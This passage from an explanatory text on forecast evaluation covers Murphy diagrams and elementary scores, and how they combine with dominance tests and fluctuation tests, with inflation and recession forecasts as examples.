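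Ehm and colleagues also interpret the elementary score as an investor's regret, the amount lost compared with someone who knew the outcome. The investor can pay $\theta$ for a project that will return $y$, and invests if the forecast return is above $\theta$. Suppose the price is 3. If the forecast is 2 and the return is 5, the investor stays out and misses a profit of 2. If the forecast is 5 and the return is 2, the investor invests and loses 1. When the forecast and the return are on the same side of the price, the decision was right and the score is zero, even if the forecast was far off.

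When two forecasts compete, only thresholds between them matter, because at any other threshold both lead to the same decision. With $x_{1,t}$ and $x_{2,t}$ for the two forecasts, the loss difference at threshold $\theta$ is

$$d_t(\theta) = \begin{cases} y_t - \theta & \text{if } x_{1,t} \le \theta < x_{2,t}, \\ \theta - y_t & \text{if } x_{2,t} \le \theta < x_{1,t}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

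As before, a positive value favours forecast 2.

### Reading the diagram

A Murphy diagram plots each forecast's average elementary score over the evaluation sample against $\theta$, and the lower curve is better. A second plot often shows the difference between the curves, $D(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_t(\theta)$. Ehm and colleagues named the diagram after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who studied similar plots for weather forecasts in 1977.

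For Patton's two forecasters, the expected difference consists of straight lines between these points:

| Threshold $\theta$ | −5 | −1.25 | −0.83 | 0 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected $D(\theta)$ | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 |

Forecaster 2 is more useful to someone who acts when the outcome is expected to exceed −3, because that person mostly needs to know whether a crisis is coming. At a threshold of zero, the decision depends on the local information that forecaster 1 provides. The area above the axis is 0.391 and the area below it is 0.297. Twice the net area is 0.19, the gap between the mean squared errors. This gap is small because two larger differences nearly cancel. A loss that puts more weight on high thresholds reverses the ranking.

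One forecast dominates another if its expected elementary score is no higher at any threshold. Its expected loss is then no higher under any consistent loss, because the weights are never negative. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) notes that checking this condition is easier than checking every loss directly. In a sample, it is enough to compare the average scores at and just below each forecast value, because $D(\theta)$ is a straight line between those values.

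Murphy curves computed from a sample cannot prove that one forecast dominates the other in expectation, nor rule it out when they cross. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) warns that noise in the outcomes distorts the curves. It also advises against expecting dominance between two models of roughly equal accuracy, such as a gradient-boosted model and a neural network.

If the curves really do cross, someone still has to choose a forecast. Patton concludes that whoever commissions forecasts should announce one specific loss in advance, so that forecasters can adapt their imperfect models to it. Ehm and colleagues agree where forecasters are paid for accuracy, but point out that a weather service has many users whose costs it does not know. The diagram is more useful to these users than a single ranking, because each can look up the relevant threshold. *A User-Focused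 Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes a change to thunderstorm forecasts that helped users who act at a probability of 30% or more and harmed those who act just below 30%.

A Murphy diagram does not show why a forecast does badly. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes, forecast probabilities may be systematically too high or too low, or they may fail to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, and telling these faults apart requires other plots.

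### Inflation and recession forecasts

Ehm and colleagues compared the professional survey with the Michigan survey on annual US consumer price inflation, using 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. The curves clearly cross, with the professionals scoring lower at low thresholds and the households scoring lower at high thresholds. Ehm and colleagues suggest that this pattern reflects the years of high inflation up to 1992, which the households predicted better.

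That explanation involves dates as well as thresholds. A threshold of 5% affects the comparison only in quarters when one survey predicted more than 5% and the other did not, and those quarters are likely to be concentrated in the early years. We therefore cannot tell from the diagram whether households forecast better whenever inflation is high or only forecast better before 1992. The difference may also be due to chance, since the 95% confidence bands around $D(\theta)$ include zero at every threshold.

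In the recession example, the outcome is 1 if real GDP falls in the current quarter and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is a probability. The threshold $\theta$ is the cost of precautions as a share of the loss they would prevent. The penalty is $\theta$ for acting on a false alarm and $1-\theta$ for failing to act before a recession. Ehm and colleagues used 186 quarters from 1968 to 2014 to compare the professional survey with a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates.

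The survey had a lower average score than the model at every threshold, so in this sample it was better for all users. The confidence bands exclude zero only at low thresholds, where precautions are cheap. Ehm and colleagues attribute part of the survey's advantage to news from within the quarter, which the model does not use. The model does relatively better at longer horizons, where such news matters less.

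The bands are pointwise, so each one is a Diebold-Mariano test at a single threshold, with a 5% chance of wrongly excluding zero there. As with trying several window lengths, looking at many thresholds makes it more likely that at least one band will exclude zero by chance. But bands that include zero everywhere do not show that the forecasts are equally good, because modest differences at many thresholds can add up to a significant difference in squared error.

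### Testing all thresholds together

Ehm and Krüger (2017), in *Forecast dominance testing via sign randomization*, test the hypothesis that forecast 1 dominates forecast 2. Their statistic measures only the part of the difference that contradicts it:

$$T_1 = \int \max\{\sqrt{T}\,D(\theta),\,0\}\,d\theta.$$

To estimate how large this can be by chance, they use the simple wild bootstrap described earlier, multiplying each date's whole curve $d_t(\theta)$ by one random sign. Using the same sign at every threshold preserves the correlation between thresholds.

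On the recession data, the test rejects the hypothesis that the interest-rate model dominates the survey ($p = 0.010$, or 0.002 for a version that squares the positive differences). It does not reject the opposite hypothesis, that the survey dominates the model ($p = 0.99$), but this does not prove that the survey dominates, since the test might have missed a small advantage for the model at some threshold.

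The one-sided version of the test relies on an inequality that Ehm and Krüger conjecture but do not prove. In their simulations with 200 dates, the rate of false rejections was close to the intended 5%. Assigning random signs removes any serial correlation, so the simple version suits one-step-ahead forecasts better than forecasts whose errors overlap.

Zhu and Timmermann's objection also applies, even more strongly, to the conditional form of the hypothesis. If the two forecasts are known and differ, then at any threshold $\theta$ between them the expected value of $d_t(\theta)$ is, up to sign, the expected outcome minus $\theta$. This difference cannot be zero at every such threshold, so equality at each date and threshold is impossible. Ehm and Krüger's main example avoids this problem by conditioning only on past forecasts and outcomes, while each forecaster also has private information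 about the current outcome. This approach does not work for forecasts that anyone can compute from past data.

Yen and Yen (2017), in *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles with the Extremal Consistent Loss Functions*, test expected scores without this conditioning. They use the largest value of $\sqrt{T}\,D(\theta)$ over all thresholds and find its critical value by resampling blocks of dates, which preserves serial correlation. One of their simulations shows what a test on the squared error can miss. The outcome is

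$$y = 0.4 + 0.5\,w_1 + 0.2\,w_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent standard normal variables. Forecast 1 is $0.8 + w_1$ and forecast 2 is $0.8 + 0.4\,w_2$, so each uses one predictor and doubles both its coefficient and the constant. Both have a mean squared error of 1.45. The Diebold-Mariano test on squared errors rejected at about its nominal rate, as it should. The joint test rejected much more often, and increasingly so in longer samples, because the forecasts differ under other consistent losses.

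Searching over thresholds reduces a test's power when the usual loss would have found the difference anyway. Barendse and Patton (2022), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter*, simulated daily returns and forecast their 5% quantile, the level that returns fall below on 5% of days. Quantiles have their own family of consistent losses and their own elementary scores. The better forecast came from the type of volatility model that generated the data. The two rival forecasts came from RiskMetrics, which weights recent squared returns by a fixed formula, and from the 5% quantile of the latest 250 returns. The table shows how often each test detected that the rival was worse.

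| Rival | Days | Diebold-Mariano, one standard loss | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskMetrics | 500 | 19% | 4–6% |
| RiskMetrics | 2,000 | 49% | 13–15% |
| Latest 250 returns | 500 | 45% | 36–39% |
| Latest 250 returns | 2,000 | 95% | 81–88% |

The range comes from using between 50 and 250 thresholds. Some of the power may be lost because Barendse and Patton do not divide by a standard error. They chose not to because the standard error is zero when no day contributes, which can happen at extreme thresholds.

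Barendse and Patton also suggest running the test in both directions. If it rejects in only one direction, the evidence favours one forecast throughout. If it rejects in both, each forecast is better at some thresholds, and the crossing in the diagram is probably real. If it rejects in neither, the forecasts may be equally good or the sample may be too short. They treat the combined result as a guide rather than a formal test, since each direction has its own chance of error.

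Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, built a similar test for forecasts of expected shortfall, the average return on the worst days. They tested many thresholds separately, then corrected the p-values for multiple testing by randomly swapping the two forecasts' labels at each date. For the S&P 500 from 2006 to 2016, they rejected the hypothesis that a method using only past daily returns dominates a model using price movements within the day. Their theory assumes that forecasts and outcomes have a stable joint distribution, which rules out structural breaks. They describe dominance as holding on average over time. Yen and Yen make similar assumptions, as do Barendse and Patton. An analyst who suspects that relative accuracy has changed therefore also needs to compare the forecasts at different dates.

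### Dates and thresholds in one table

The values of $d_t(\theta)$ form a table with a row for each date and a column for each threshold. The Diebold-Mariano test averages over the whole table, using the weights that the chosen loss gives to the thresholds. The fluctuation test averages across each row with the same weights, and then over windows of consecutive rows. The Murphy diagram averages down each column.

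Three small tables show what these averages can miss. Each covers two halves of the sample and two equally weighted thresholds, and the entries are expected loss differences. In the following table, forecast 2 is better at both thresholds in the first half and worse at both in the second.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Second half | −1 | −1 | −1 |
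| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row averages differ, so a fluctuation test could detect the reversal. The two curves in a Murphy diagram would coincide apart from noise because both column averages are zero.

Suppose forecast 1 is always 0, forecast 2 is always 4, and the outcome averages 2. Both forecasts have the same expected squared error. At a threshold of 1, only a user of forecast 2 invests, and gains 1 on average. At a threshold of 3, the same user loses 1 on average.

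| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | +1 | −1 | 0 |

This difference appears only in the Murphy diagram. A fluctuation test on squared errors has nothing to find, however long the sample.

If the forecasters swap places halfway through, so that forecast 1 becomes 4 and forecast 2 becomes 0, the signs in the second half reverse:

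| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every average is zero, so neither tool shows a difference. But a user with a threshold of 1 should have followed forecast 2 in the first half and forecast 1 in the second. Something like this could happen if one institution was too pessimistic and another too optimistic, and both then overcorrected.

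### Using both tools

An analyst has to keep both the date and the threshold to find the pattern in the last table, for instance by drawing a separate Murphy diagram for each part of the sample. In the example, the curves would cross in opposite directions in the two halves. However, halving the sample makes the confidence bands about 1.4 times as wide. The analyst should also choose the split before looking at the losses. Two periods and ten thresholds give 20 pointwise comparisons, each with a 5% chance of error. Running one joint test per half at the 2.5% level would keep the overall chance of a false rejection to about 5%.

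The alternative is to fix a threshold and run the fluctuation test on that elementary score. At a threshold of 1, the last table becomes an ordinary reversal, from $+1$ to $-1$. The R package *murphydiagram* has functions for both approaches. In its manual page for the fluctuation test, Krueger applies the test to the professional and Michigan inflation forecasts at a threshold of 3%. This compares how well the two surveys would have guided a decision that depends on whether inflation will exceed 3%.

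Such a test may use much less data than it seems to, because the loss difference is zero except in quarters when the two surveys are on opposite sides of 3%. If that happened in one quarter out of five, a window of half the 129 quarters would contain about 13 informative quarters, and a window of a tenth would contain two or three. An average of so few values is unlikely to be close to normal. If the informative quarters also cluster in one period, the variance changes over time, which can cause false alarms.

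Repeating the fluctuation test at the 5% level for five thresholds raises the chance of a false rejection to as much as 25%. Testing each threshold at the 1% level would bring that limit back to 5%, but the package has critical values only for the 5% and 10% levels, so the analyst would have to simulate new ones. The analyst could instead extend Ehm and Krüger's random signs to rolling windows, recording the largest statistic over all windows and thresholds in each round. This would account for searching over both windows and thresholds, but its power would probably be low, and its error rates would need to be checked in simulations first. An analyst with a particular decision in mind can avoid most of these problems by fixing one threshold in advance, such as a central bank's inflation target.

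By default, the package's function for plotting the difference between two Murphy curves also ignores serial correlation (Krueger, *Murphy diagrams to visualize forecast comparisons*), so its confidence bands are too narrow when the loss differences are positively correlated over time. The manual's inflation example allows for four lags, but if the forecasts' ranking at some threshold reversed during the sample, the extra lags would widen the band there, just as they reduce the fluctuation test's power.
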